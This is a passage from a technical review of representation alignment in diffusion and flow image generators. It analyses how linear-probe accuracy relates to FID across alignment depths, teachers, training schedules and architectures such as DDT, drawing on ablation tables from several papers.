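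The direction of the relationship also depends on the image score. Probe accuracy agrees closely with FID, but across the seven teachers, higher accuracy went with worse sFID, a variant that retains some spatial layout (rank correlation +0.61). MAE had the lowest probe accuracy and the best sFID (4.89), while CLIP had the worst sFID (5.25). This is weak evidence, since the scores span only 0.36 and about one in twelve random orderings would give a correlation at least as high.

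### Removing the parts that serve generation

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning*, wanted good representations and were willing to give up image generation, so they removed the parts that mainly serve generation from a DiT-L, one by one. They treated the first 12 of its 24 layers as an encoder and always probed the output of layer 12. Each row of the table includes all the changes in the rows above it.

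| Change | Probe accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original DiT-L | 57.5% | 11.6 |
| Remove the class label | 62.5% | 30.9 |
| Remove the autoencoder's perceptual loss | 58.4% | 54.3 |
| Remove the autoencoder's adversarial loss | 59.0% | 75.6 |
| Replace the noise schedule | 63.4% | 93.2 |

The paper reports the first change inconsistently. Its text gives 62.1% accuracy and an FID of 34.2, while its table gives 62.5% and 30.9, but in either case accuracy rises by about five points and FID gets far worse. Chen and Liu's group suggest that without the class label as an input, the network has to infer the class from the noisy patches, which makes the class easier to decode from its hidden states. FID rises because a generator with labels can produce images of one class at a time, whereas one without them has to cover all of ImageNet. The images can therefore get worse even if the layers process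 the patches as well as before.

The next two changes concern the image autoencoder. Its perceptual loss compares real and reconstructed images in the feature space of a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, so some class information can enter the latents before the diffusion transformer receives them. Removing this loss lowered probe accuracy by 4.1 points and raised FID by 23.4, so both measures got worse. Part of the rise in FID probably comes from the autoencoder's decoder, which was also trained without the perceptual loss.

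The adversarial loss trains the autoencoder against a second network that learns to distinguish reconstructions from real images. Removing this loss raised FID by another 21.3 points but increased accuracy by only 0.6.

Finally, Chen and Liu's group changed how much noise the network sees in training. The usual schedule for a DiT includes many very noisy images, because sampling has to start from pure noise. The new schedule included a larger share of nearly clean images, which are closer to what a classifier needs. Probe accuracy rose by 4.4 points, but image quality worsened, with FID rising by 17.6.

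Across the paper's five rows, accuracy and FID have a rank correlation of +0.7, so higher accuracy tended to go with worse images, although the paper says that representation quality "is not correlated to generation quality". But 14 of the 120 possible orderings of five networks would give a correlation at least that high. More importantly, the rows are not a fair sample of possible designs, because the changes were chosen to favour recognition over generation, and FID got worse at every step. The effect of each change is therefore more informative than any correlation across the rows. Two changes clearly improved accuracy but made the images worse, one made both worse, and one made the images worse but left accuracy about the same.

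From that point on, the paper reports only accuracy. Replacing the autoencoder with a simple linear compression of each patch raised it to 65.1%. Predicting the clean latent instead of the noise lowered it to 62.4%, and further simplifications brought it back to 64.5%. Mild data augmentation then raised it to 65.0%, and training four times as long raised it to 69.6%. A larger network also improved accuracy. Size and training time therefore improve probe accuracy even in a model no longer designed to generate good images.

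### Extra losses that raise accuracy

Some more recent methods set out to improve the representation without harming the images. The class-token method in *Representation by Design in Generation* adds a loss to a generator that already learns from a slowly updated average of its own weights, with no outside encoder. In training, each image appears in two versions with independent noise. The generator turns each version $v$ into a class token $c^{(v)}$, and the averaged copy produces its own token $\bar c^{(v)}$ from a cleaner version. The new loss matches the tokens across the two versions:

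$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(g(c^{(1)}),\bar c^{(2)}\big)+\cos\big(g(c^{(2)}),\bar c^{(1)}\big)\Big]$$

Here $g$ is a small projection head. The noise differs between the versions, so the tokens can match only through what the versions share, mainly the image content. The baseline has the same network, class token and other losses, so only this term differs.

After a million steps on ImageNet, linear-probe accuracy rose from 63.5% to 72.9% for the class token and from 60.0% to 70.1% for the averaged patches, while FID worsened negligibly, from 5.12 to 5.26. The same loss improved a text-to-image model's images, lowering FID from 2.52 to 2.37, but the paper reports no probe for that model, so it does not show both measures improving in the same network.

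The gain in patch accuracy also depends on the layer. At block 18, where the class-token loss applies, patch accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. The ten-point gain appears at block 20, which supplies the targets for a separate patch loss that both networks share.

In a set of shorter runs, *Representation by Design in Generation* varied the weight of the class-token loss from 0 to 0.5, trained for 100,000 steps and measured accuracy at block 18 with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Class-token accuracy rose from 42.9% to 64.1%, while FID worsened from 17.8 to 21.8. Across the seven weights, the rank correlation between accuracy and FID is +0.82, which fewer than one in fifty random orderings would reach. The loss and the measurement both stayed at the same block, so a change in probe position cannot explain why FID worsened as accuracy rose. At the weight chosen for the long runs, the loss added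 1.4 to FID after 100,000 steps but only 0.14 after a million. The increase in FID may therefore largely disappear with longer training, although the paper has only one run for each setting.

A single intervention improved both probe accuracy and image quality in normalizing flows, a different family of generators. A flow is an invertible network that turns images into noise in one direction and, with the same weights, noise into images in the other. Training uses the first direction and maximises the probability that the flow assigns to real images. *Flowing Backwards* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) aligned a flow called TARFlow with a pretrained vision encoder while running it in the generating direction. The method converts a training image into noise, holds that noise fixed, then runs the flow in reverse and compares its intermediate features with the encoder's. The alignment loss updates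 only the blocks that the reverse pass has used by the point of comparison.

Their accuracy measure is not a linear probe and involves no trained classifier. They give the flow an equal mixture of all the class embeddings $e_j$ as its label, and ask which class would raise the probability of the image fastest if its share in the mixture grew:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_k\; \frac{\partial}{\partial a_k}\,\log p\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_j \mathrm{softmax}(a)_j\, e_j\Big)\bigg|_{a=0}$$

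This measures how well the model's probabilities connect images with labels. A flow could score poorly even if a linear probe could predict the class from its hidden states, so the percentages are not comparable with probe accuracies.

On 64×64 images, after a million steps, alignment raised probe accuracy from 40.0% to 57.0% and lowered FID from 11.76 to 11.25. On 256×256 images, accuracy rose from 40.2% to 56.2% and FID fell from 13.05 to 12.79. These FIDs come from only 4,096 generated images each, which makes small differences less reliable. With the standard 50,000 images, alignment still lowered FID, from 4.21 to 3.69 at 64×64 and from 5.15 to 4.95 at 256×256.

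Even so, choosing which blocks to align involved a trade-off. TARFlow has eight blocks, numbered from the image side, so generation starts at block 8 and ends at block 1. The table shows results on 64×64 images after 400,000 steps. "Local" alignment updates only the aligned blocks.

| Alignment | FID | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.91 | 37.4% |
| Blocks 1 and 2, local | 12.73 | 61.6% |
| Blocks 7 and 8, local | 12.12 | 55.1% |
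| Blocks 7 and 8, reversed pass | 11.93 | 55.2% |

All three aligned flows had higher accuracy and better images than the unaligned one. Among the three, aligning the last blocks of the generating pass gave the highest accuracy and the worst images, much as deep alignment does in a SiT. The accuracy measure uses the whole flow regardless of which blocks are aligned. *Flowing Backwards* attributes the worse images to alignment constraining the final steps of synthesis.

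In these flows, as in the DDPM experiments, longer training did not always improve both measures. Between 400,000 and a million steps, the unaligned model's FID for 256×256 images improved from 13.82 to 13.05, while its probe accuracy fell from 46.0% to 40.2%.

### Correlations across groups and within them

Probe accuracy and image quality can rise together because one affects the other or because a common cause affects both. Larger networks trained for longer tend to predict noise or pixels more accurately, and linear probes tend to identify the class more accurately from these networks' hidden states. Across models that differ mainly in size and training, the two measures will therefore be closely related even if neither affects the other. An intervention that changes one measure without changing the common cause can break or reverse this relation.

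An invented example shows how much the two kinds of comparison can differ. A laboratory trains generators for three lengths of time and tries three alignment depths at each length. Each cell gives probe accuracy and FID.

| Training | Shallow | Middle | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50%, 30 | 52%, 31 | 54%, 32 |
| Medium | 60%, 20 | 62%, 21 | 64%, 22 |
| Long | 70%, 10 | 72%, 11 | 74%, 12 |

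Within each row, deeper alignment raises accuracy by two points and FID by one, so the two have a correlation of exactly +1 and higher accuracy accompanies worse images. From one row to the next, accuracy rises by ten points and FID falls by ten, so image quality improves with accuracy.

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the values themselves instead of ranks, combines these two patterns. Its numerator multiplies each network's distance from the average accuracy by its distance from the average FID, and adds up the nine products. This sum splits into a part between the rows and a part within them:

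$$\underbrace{3\,\big[(-10)(10)+0+(10)(-10)\big]}_{\text{between rows}\;=\;-600}+\underbrace{3\,\big[(-2)(-1)+0+(2)(1)\big]}_{\text{within rows}\;=\;+12}=-588$$

The squared distances add up to 624 for accuracy and 606 for FID, so the pooled correlation is

$$r=\frac{-588}{\sqrt{624\times 606}}\approx -0.96$$

When all nine networks are plotted together, higher probe accuracy corresponds almost perfectly to better images. But anyone who used that plot to choose an alignment depth would pick the worst one every time. Both correlations are correct, but only the one within rows is relevant to choosing a depth.

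In the networks of Yu and colleagues, the correlation between accuracy and FID depends on which networks are grouped together. Their comparisons of seven teachers and six depths contain 12 different networks, because the one aligned with DINOv2-L at layer 8 belongs to both. The rank correlation is −0.90 across the teachers and +0.94 across the depths. Pooling all 12 networks gives −0.27, which describes neither comparison and would have been different if the researchers had tested more depths or teachers.

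When probe accuracy and image quality are correlated across model sizes or training times, it is reasonable to expect that, of two similar generators trained in similar ways, the one with higher probe accuracy will make better images. This prediction becomes unreliable once a larger model or longer training no longer improves both measures. Anyone who had chosen a DDPM checkpoint by its probe accuracy would have stopped at around 1,000 passes and missed the later improvement in FID.

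When researchers change one component and hold the rest fixed, they can make a causal claim about that component. Replacing MAE-L with DINOv2-L as the teacher lowered FID by 2.5 and raised probe accuracy by 10.8 points, and the teacher is the most likely reason for both. But the two teachers differ in many other ways that could have helped the generator, so this result does not show that the images improved because the class became easier to decode.

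Researchers can change probe accuracy only indirectly, by changing something else that may also affect the images in other ways. Removing the class label, replacing the noise schedule and increasing the class-token weight all raised probe accuracy, but none of them lowered FID, so higher accuracy was not enough to improve the images. It may still have helped a little in each case, with the benefit hidden by harm elsewhere in the network. To test that, researchers would have to compare interventions that raise accuracy by the same amount but differ in what they require the other layers to do.

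## What the layers after the aligned layer still have to do

To explain the depth result, Yu and colleagues hypothesize that a generator's early layers form an abstract description of the image from the noisy latent, and that its later layers turn that description back into fine detail. Aligning layer 8 of 24 provides a good description early and leaves 16 layers for the detail. Aligning layer 16 leaves only eight, which may be too few. Their main evidence for this hypothesis is the depth comparison that prompted it.

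The second task is demanding because the network has to output a velocity. Since $x_t = x_* + t(\epsilon - x_*)$, the velocity is

$$\epsilon - x_* = \frac{x_t - x_*}{t}$$

The network receives $x_t$ and has to estimate the clean latent $x_*$. At $t=0.1$, an error in that estimate becomes ten times as large in the velocity. The last layer also needs the values of $x_t$ itself, including the noise, which the teacher's features contain no information about.

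A hidden state in SiT-L/2 has 1,024 numbers, while each patch of the latent has only 2×2×4 = 16. An aligned layer could therefore hold both the features used for alignment and the noisy patch, with the patch kept in a few directions that the projection head ignores. Whether training produces this arrangement is an empirical question.

### How many layers the detail might need

The hypothesis does not specify how many later layers are enough. In the 24-layer SiT-L/2, the best alignment depth tested was layer 8, which leaves 16 layers, or two thirds of the network. The best depth in a deeper network depends on whether the number of later layers or their share of the network stays constant.

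| What stays constant | Best depth with 28 layers | Best depth with 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers for the detail | 12 | 32 |
| Two thirds of the layers for the detail | 9 | 16 |
| 8 layers for the description | 8 | 8 |

The existing results don't show which of these predictions is correct. The first cannot hold for every model size, because SiT-B/2 benefits from alignment at layer 3 or 4 even though its 12 layers are too few to leave 16 after the aligned one. But the standard sizes differ in width as well as depth, and a wider layer may do more of the computation. A clean test would add layers while keeping the width constant.

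The unaligned SiT-XL/2 suggests that eight layers may be enough. Its probe accuracy peaks at layer 20 of 28, and if the network switches to fine detail there, it does that work in its last eight layers. A SiT-L/2 also has eight layers after layer 16. But the switch may not be clean, since a layer can refine the description and the detail at the same time.

### Gradients that agree and then conflict

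Alignment can also become less useful as training goes on, even when its depth stays the same. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, studied this by comparing the gradients of the two losses:

$$\rho_t = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{velocity}},\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REPA}}\big)$$

A small step that lowers the alignment loss also lowers the velocity loss when $\rho_t$ is positive and raises it when $\rho_t$ is negative. When $\rho_t$ is zero, the step has no first-order effect on the velocity loss.

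$\rho_t$ was measured on 960 training images for the weights of layer 8, the aligned layer of a SiT-XL/2. In the reported results, the gradients agree up to about 200,000 steps, are nearly perpendicular until about 400,000, and conflict after that. The values at low noise levels fit this pattern less closely.

| Training steps | $t=0.02$ | $t=0.06$ | $t=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
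| 300,000 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| 400,000 | −0.12 | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| 500,000 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 600,000 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 4,000,000 | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.49 |

The early agreement is slight, since a cosine of 0.07 corresponds to an angle of 86 degrees. Between 400,000 and 600,000 steps, the cosine is positive in some cases and negative in others. The gradients are clearly opposed at all three noise levels only at four million steps, when the angle at $t=0.10$ is about 120 degrees. The data therefore support a change from weak agreement to conflict, but not a turning point at 400,000 steps.

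Wang and Zhao's group also found that the two losses agree less when there is little noise. Their gradients agreed at $t=0.5$, where the image is still blurry, but were close to perpendicular from the start at $t=0.1$ and below, where sampling refines textures. The most detailed figures come from HASTE, the group's own method, which also matches the teacher's attention maps. Over seven checkpoints between 100,000 and 290,000 steps, the cosine between the gradients was always positive at $t=0.5$, from 0.04 to 0.08, and negative at five checkpoints at $t=0.05$. But at $t=0.1$ it rose from −0.06 to 0.05 within 40,000 steps, so many of the smaller differences could be ordinary fluctuation.

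A negative cosine late in training is also what one would expect from almost any added loss. At a minimum of the combined loss, the total gradient is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{velocity}} = -\lambda\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REPA}}$$

Unless both gradients are zero, their averages over all noise levels then point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. This is true even if the alignment loss moves the network only slightly away from the best velocity prediction. Opposed gradients show that the two losses favour different weights, but not how much the compromise reduces image quality.

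Wang, Zhao and their colleagues attribute the conflict to a "capacity mismatch". The generator has to model the whole distribution of images, including fine texture. The features of the teacher, DINOv2, were learned for recognition and leave out much of that texture. Early in training, the generator hasn't learned even the coarse structure of images, so the teacher's features help. Later it needs detail that those features lack, but the alignment loss keeps pulling its hidden states toward them.

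They tested part of this account by giving the teacher blurred images that contained only low frequencies. In a SiT-L/2 trained for 200,000 steps, FID improved by almost the same amount as with ordinary alignment. The early benefit therefore comes mainly from coarse structure. The experiment does not show that alignment later removes detail from the generator. The group also uses the term "capacity", but they measured the direction of gradients, which is a narrower result.

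### Removing the alignment loss during training

A more direct test of harm is to remove the loss partway through. For training step $n$ and a stopping point $\tau$, HASTE minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{velocity}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} & n < \tau\\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{velocity}} & n \ge \tau\end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}$ covers both features and attention maps. Wang and Zhao's group suggest stopping when the cosine becomes low, but a fixed step also works, and they used 100,000 steps for size B and 250,000 for L and XL. The table compares FID with and without stopping.

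| Network | Measured after | Never stopped | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-B/2 | 400,000 steps | 21.3 | 19.6 |
| SiT-L/2 | 400,000 steps | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 400,000 steps | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 500,000 steps | 8.1 | 5.3 |

Stopping alignment helped the two smaller networks. The results for SiT-XL/2 are hard to interpret, because stopping made FID 1.8 worse at 400,000 steps but 2.8 better at 500,000. In a third run, alignment stopped at 400,000 steps and FID at 500,000 was 7.4, worse than the 5.5 listed for continuous alignment at 400,000. Wang and Zhao's group mention oscillations in this network after 250,000 steps. Swings of two or three points are as large as the reported benefit, so repeated runs are needed before one can put much weight on the figure of 5.3.

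With ordinary REPA, which aligns only features, stopping alignment after 400,000 steps also improved FID, but stopping it after 100,000 made FID worse. A generator can still keep improving while alignment continues. Under continuous alignment, the FID of Yu and colleagues' SiT-XL/2 fell from 7.9 after 400,000 steps to 6.4 after a million and 5.9 after four million.

With guidance, HASTE reached an FID of 1.42 after 500 passes over the data, the same as REPA after 800. This suggests that stopping saves training time, but not that it produces a better final model. Stopping did not contribute to the paper's largest claimed speed-up, a factor of 28 over a plain SiT-XL/2, because that figure comes from a checkpoint at 250,000 steps, when HASTE removes the loss.

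If stopping the alignment loss does help, a shortage of later layers is unlikely to be the only problem, because a SiT-XL/2 aligned at layer 8 still has 20 layers after it. The benefit would suggest that the loss restricts what layer 8 can pass on. But stopping also frees the first eight layers to work on detail, so the benefit could come partly from having more layers for that work.

Wang and Zhao's group argue that the last layers should stay free of any alignment loss because those layers turn high-level structure into the final prediction, but they did not test late layers. Their three choices of layers for attention alignment in SiT-L/2 all ended at layer 8, and their gradient measurements also come from that layer. Comparing $\rho_t$ at layers 8 and 16 would show whether deeper alignment brings stronger conflict.

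### Separate networks for description and detail

Several architectures give the two tasks to different parts of the network. In the Decoupled Diffusion Transformer, introduced by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *DDT*, an encoder receives the noisy latent, the time and the class label, and computes one feature vector $z_t$ for each patch. A decoder then predicts the velocity:

$$z_t = E(x_t,t,c), \qquad \hat v = D(x_t,t,z_t)$$

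The decoder receives the noisy latent again, whereas in a plain SiT the later layers receive it only through the hidden states. The encoder features control the scales and shifts in the decoder's layers. The encoder and decoder train together on the velocity loss, with an alignment loss at an intermediate encoder layer.

Wang and Tian's group compared DDT with aligned transformers of the same size that had the same minor architectural improvements. After 400,000 steps, DDT lowered FID from 19.1 to 16.3 for size B, from 9.3 to 8.0 for L and from 8.1 to 6.6 for XL. Without those improvements, FID for size B fell less, from 22.2 to 21.1. These results fit the idea that forming a description and producing detail interfere with each other when the same stack of layers does both.

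These results fit less well with the idea that detail needs many layers. With 12 layers, the best of four splits was eight encoder layers and four decoder layers. With 24, it was 20 encoder layers and four decoder layers. For the 28-layer model, the group extrapolated this trend and used 22 encoder layers and six decoder layers. The four-layer decoder produces good images with half as many layers as the eight that remain after layer 16 in a SiT-L/2. The comparison is imperfect because the encoder layers after the aligned one may also prepare detail.

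Once the image has been encoded, most of the decoder's remaining work seems to be local. In the 12-layer model, replacing attention in the decoder with small convolutions, which combine only neighbouring patches, raised FID from 16.3 to 17.0. Processing every patch separately raised it to 24.1.

In *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026) trained DDT without any alignment loss, so no teacher shaped the encoder. The table shows their highest probe accuracy across all encoder layers and noise levels.

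| Network | Encoder and decoder layers | Probe accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDT-L/2 | 20 and 4 | 59.6% | 8.98 |
| DDT-L/2 | 12 and 12 | 51.0% | 8.82 |
| DDT-RFE-L/2 | 12 and 12 | 60.9% | 7.68 |

Moving eight layers from the encoder to the decoder tripled the decoder's depth and lowered probe accuracy by 8.6 points, but barely changed FID. The large advantage of the 20–4 split in the original DDT may therefore depend on alignment, although Ji and colleagues also used a different optimiser and a larger batch.

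DDT-RFE, their own variant, removes the residual connections from the encoder, so each layer replaces the hidden state instead of adding to it. The decoder receives the sum of the patch embeddings and all the encoder layers' outputs:

$$z_t = \sum_{l=0}^{L} h_l, \qquad h_l = f_l(h_{l-1})$$

An encoder layer can then discard detail without making it unavailable to the decoder. With the same 12–12 split, this improved both probe accuracy and FID. The new network also needed a different initialisation. Adding that initialisation and the combined output to the ordinary 20–4 DDT raised FID to 10.90, so those two changes alone do not explain the gain. The gain did not extend to sFID, which worsened from 4.80 to 5.37.

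In one ablation, Ji and colleagues gave the decoder only the last encoder layer's output instead of the sum. They also had to remove the learned output scales, because training otherwise went badly wrong. Probe accuracy fell only from 60.9% to 60.7%, but FID rose from 7.68 to 8.34. The number of layers was the same, so the loss in image quality probably came from the decoder losing direct access to earlier features, though the missing scales may have contributed.

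Two other designs separate the tasks. In *DeCo* (2025), a transformer models the coarse structure of a downsampled image, and a light decoder adds detail using the full-resolution noisy image. *UniDDT* (2026) combines image understanding and generation in one model but keeps a separate decoder for generation.

For the layers that make the final prediction, width may matter more than number. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) adds a DDT-style head to a transformer that generates the features of a pretrained encoder. A head with two layers of width 2,048 did much better than one with six layers of width 1,152, using a similar amount of compute. Doubling the wide head to four layers did not help. This is another case in which adding layers did not improve output, though it may not carry over to SiT because these heads generate encoder features instead of ordinary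 latents.

### Intermediate losses in classifiers

Image classifiers with losses at intermediate layers are a useful comparison. Multi-exit networks such as MSDNet have classifiers at several depths, so they can classify easy images without running the later layers. Locally supervised learning divides the network into modules and trains them separately. Images still pass through all the modules, but the gradient stops at each boundary.

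Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, split a ResNet-32 into modules and trained it on CIFAR-10. Each module had its own linear classifier and learned only from that classifier's loss. Test error rose with the number of modules.

| Modules | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 7.4% | 10.3% | 16.1% | 21.2% | 24.6% |

They then froze the networks and trained a linear probe on every layer. In the divided networks, the first module or first few had much higher probe accuracy than the same layers of a network trained as a whole, but later modules added little. In the whole network, accuracy kept rising with depth and ended higher than in the divided ones.

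To find out why, they estimated how much information each layer retained about the image $x$ and the label $y$. They trained one network to reconstruct the image from the layer's features $h$, and another to classify it from them. In the network trained as a whole, information about the image fell gradually, while information about the label stayed constant. In the divided networks, both fell sharply in the first few modules. Later modules cannot make up the loss:

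$$I(h_{k+1};y) \le I(h_k;y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable contains about another. An early module with few layers can make some of the class information easy to decode but discard the rest, which a deeper network could have used.

These estimates depend on how well the auxiliary networks learn, so a low value may also mean that the information has become hard to extract. The remedy gives further support to the explanation. The group's InfoPro loss rewards each module for keeping the image reconstructible as well as the class predictable:

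$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoPro}} \le -\lambda_1 I(h;x) - \lambda_2 I(h;y)$$

Training minimises the right-hand side. With this loss, modular training achieved accuracy comparable to ordinary training while using at most 40% of the memory, but performance fell sharply as $\lambda_1$ approached zero. It was therefore important for the final result to preserve information that did not help the local classifier.

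In these classifiers, early losses hurt performance, whereas in REPA, aligning deep layers does. One reason for the difference is that local training blocks the gradient from later modules, so nothing trains the first module of a divided ResNet to keep the information they need. In a SiT aligned at layer 8, the velocity loss still trains the first eight layers, and discarding useful detail there makes the velocity prediction worse.

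The other reason is that classifiers and generators have different final tasks. A classifier's last layers must make the class easy to decode, and the local loss trains them to do this. The same loss is harmful in early layers, which should keep information that only later layers can use. A generator's last layers must encode the velocity, which differs from the teacher's features in both detail and noise, so alignment works better at an early or middle layer. In both cases, an added loss does harm when it trains a layer to produce something other than what the rest of the network needs from it.

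This reconciles the two findings but does not prove that deep alignment discards detail. The hidden states are large enough to hold that detail, and the alignment loss does not directly penalise keeping it.

### Too few layers or the wrong content

Some results support the view that the aligned layer passes on the wrong content. In the *U-REPA* experiments, a SiT with skip connections could be aligned with fewer layers left, perhaps because early detail could bypass the aligned layer. Similarly, the less restrictive vision-language target worked best with only four of 12 layers remaining. However, deep alignment still did harm in *SRA 2* when the target was changed to autoencoder features, although these contain more detail than a vision encoder's. They still represent the clean image and lack the noise that the velocity includes.

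A decisive experiment would independently vary the number of layers before and after the aligned layer, keeping width constant. It would also give some networks a second copy of the noisy latent just after the aligned layer, as DDT does. Each network would be compared with an unaligned version that has the same layers and connections, because deeper networks usually generate better images even without alignment. The table gives the predicted percentage improvement in FID over the unaligned version.

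| Layers up to the aligned one | Layers after it | Second copy of the latent | Prediction if too few layers remain | Prediction if the content is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | no | large | large |
| 16 | 8 | no | smaller | smaller |
| 8 | 8 | no | smaller | large |
| 16 | 16 | no | large | smaller |
| 16 | 8 | yes | smaller | large |

The first two rows repeat the known depth result, and the other three distinguish between the explanations. If the share of layers after the aligned layer matters rather than their number, the 8+8 and 16+16 networks should benefit about equally, since both are aligned at the midpoint.

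The result from the 16+16 network could still be ambiguous. Its sixteen later layers might recover detail that the aligned layer had kept in a form that is hard to use, and then both explanations would be partly right. One check is to freeze each network and train a decoder to reconstruct $x_t$ from layer 16, much as Wang and Ni's group did for their classifiers. If the reconstruction is poor only in the aligned networks, alignment has removed detail or made it hard to extract. The original hypothesis is probably right if the reconstruction is equally good with and without alignment, and extra layers restore the benefit while a second copy of the latent does not.

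## Class information and spatial structure in the aligned features

The usual linear probe averages features over the patches, so it measures class information but not spatial layout, which a generator also needs. Features can therefore give high probe accuracy and still be poor for generation, which is another possible reason probe accuracy and image quality diverge.

### Two layouts with the same average

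For example, an image might have four patches in a 2×2 grid, where each bird patch has the vector (1, 0) and each sky patch has (0, 1).

| | Bird on the left | Bird on a diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | bird, sky | bird, sky |
| Bottom row | bird, sky | sky, bird |
| Average vector | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Mean similarity of adjacent patches | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean similarity of diagonal pairs | 0 | 1 |

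Any probe applied to the average gives the same prediction for both layouts, although the second splits the bird into two pieces that touch only at a corner. The similarities between patches, however, distinguish the two layouts.

Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters for Representation Alignment*, turned such similarities into scores for a teacher's features. Let $K(i,j)$ be the cosine similarity between patches $i$ and $j$, and $d(i,j)$ the number of rows plus columns between them. Their main score, local versus distant similarity (LDS), is

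$$\mathrm{LDS} = \mathbb{E}\big[K(i,j)\mid 0<d(i,j)<r\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[K(i,j)\mid d(i,j)\ge r\big]$$

averaged over images, with $r$ normally half the height of the grid. For the tiny grid above, $r=2$ separates adjacent patches from diagonal ones. The left-hand layout then scores 0.5 and the diagonal one −1.

They defined three other measures. CDS is the rate at which similarity falls with distance. SRSS uses object masks to compare a patch's similarity to another patch of the same object with its similarity to a patch outside that object. RMSC is the typical distance of the patch vectors, scaled to unit length, from their mean. It measures how much the patches differ and, unlike the others, does not depend on their positions, so both layouts in the example have an RMSC of 0.71.

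### Twenty-seven teachers

Singh and Leng's group aligned a SiT-XL/2 with each of 27 pretrained encoders and compared the resulting FIDs with properties of the encoders. The table gives the absolute value of each Pearson correlation.

| Property of the teacher | Correlation with FID |
|---|---|
| Linear-probe accuracy | 0.26 |
| CDS | 0.847 |
| LDS | 0.852 |
| SRSS | 0.885 |
| RMSC | 0.888 |

Squaring these correlations shows that probe accuracy accounts for about 7% of the variation in FID, while the spatial measures account for between 72% and 79%. If the 27 encoders were independent samples, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from −0.58 to 0.13 for accuracy and from −0.93 to −0.70 for LDS. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the encoders come from the same few families, but the gap is wide enough that this probably doesn't matter much.

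The result also holds for the smaller SiT-B and SiT-L, and when FID is replaced with CMMD, an image score that does not use FID's Inception features. The spatial measures had correlations above 0.88 with CMMD, while probe accuracy had a correlation of only 0.074.

This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues' comparison of seven teachers, in which higher probe accuracy went with better images. But they measured accuracy at the generator's aligned layer, whereas the accuracies here are the teachers' own. The link also depends on which teachers are included. Singh and Leng's group found a weak link between higher accuracy and better images, but it became a weak link with worse images when they removed two outliers. Those outliers, MAE-L and MoCov3-L, were both among Yu's seven teachers.

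RMSC ignores position and still has the highest correlation, so the comparison does not establish that layout itself matters. It may be enough for a teacher to give different parts of an image clearly different vectors. In real encoders the two properties probably occur together, since neighbouring patches usually show the same thing.

FID and probe accuracy can disagree widely for individual teachers. PE-Core-G is a general-purpose encoder with 1.88 billion parameters, and PE-Spatial-B is a much smaller model derived from it and tuned for spatial tasks. SAM2-S is the small encoder of a model that outlines objects, and WebSSL-1B was trained on unlabeled web images. All FIDs are for SiT-XL/2 without guidance.

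| Teacher | Teacher's probe accuracy | FID after 100,000 steps | FID after 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM2-S | 24.1% | 25.3 | 9.5 |
| PE-Spatial-B | 53.1% | about 21 | not reported |
| DINOv2-B | 71.7% | 19.3 | 7.8 |
| WebSSL-1B | 76.0% | 26.1 | 9.4 |
| PE-Core-G | 82.8% | 32.3 | 10.4 |

The paper gives the FID for PE-Spatial-B as 21.0 in one place and 22.0 in another, but both are more than ten points better than PE-Core-G's. SAM2-S also had a better FID than PE-Core-G, even though its linear-probe accuracy was less than a third of PE-Core-G's.

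Most of these differences shrink with longer training. SAM2-S's lead over PE-Core-G fell from 7.0 points at 100,000 steps to 0.9 at 400,000. In the smaller SiT-B/2, WebSSL-1B was slightly better than PE-Spatial-B after 400,000 steps (23.5 against 24.3), the reverse of their order in the table. The spatial measures may therefore be better at predicting how quickly a teacher helps than at predicting the final result.

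Even so, a teacher with very little class information can provide most of the benefit. Without alignment, SiT-XL/2 had an FID of about 17.2 after 400,000 training steps. Aligning it with SAM2-S lowered the FID by 7.7 points, about four fifths of the improvement from DINOv2-B. Singh and Leng's group also got decent gains from SIFT and HOG, which are hand-designed descriptors of local edges and gradients.

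### Adding class information to every patch

A correlation across such different encoders cannot isolate the effect of class information. The most informative experiment in *What Matters for Representation Alignment* changes the features of a single teacher, DINOv2. Singh and Leng's group added a multiple of DINOv2's class token $c$, its summary of the whole image, to every patch vector $p_i$:

$$p_i^{\text{new}} = p_i + \alpha\, c$$

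They then trained generators to match the mixed features. As $\alpha$ increased from 0 to 0.5, the teacher's probe accuracy rose steadily from 70.7% to 78.5%, while FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. The encoder was the same throughout, so differences in model size or training data cannot explain the result.

The four-patch example shows how this can happen. Suppose the vectors have a third coordinate for class information, so that bird is (1, 0, 0), sky is (0, 1, 0) and the class token is (0, 0, 2). With $\alpha=0.5$, the patches become (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The average now contains class information, which helps a probe. But the similarity between bird and sky rises from 0 to 0.5, and the LDS of the left-hand layout falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

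The mixing has not erased the layout, because the difference between any two patches is the same as before:

$$p_i^{\text{new}} - p_j^{\text{new}} = p_i - p_j$$

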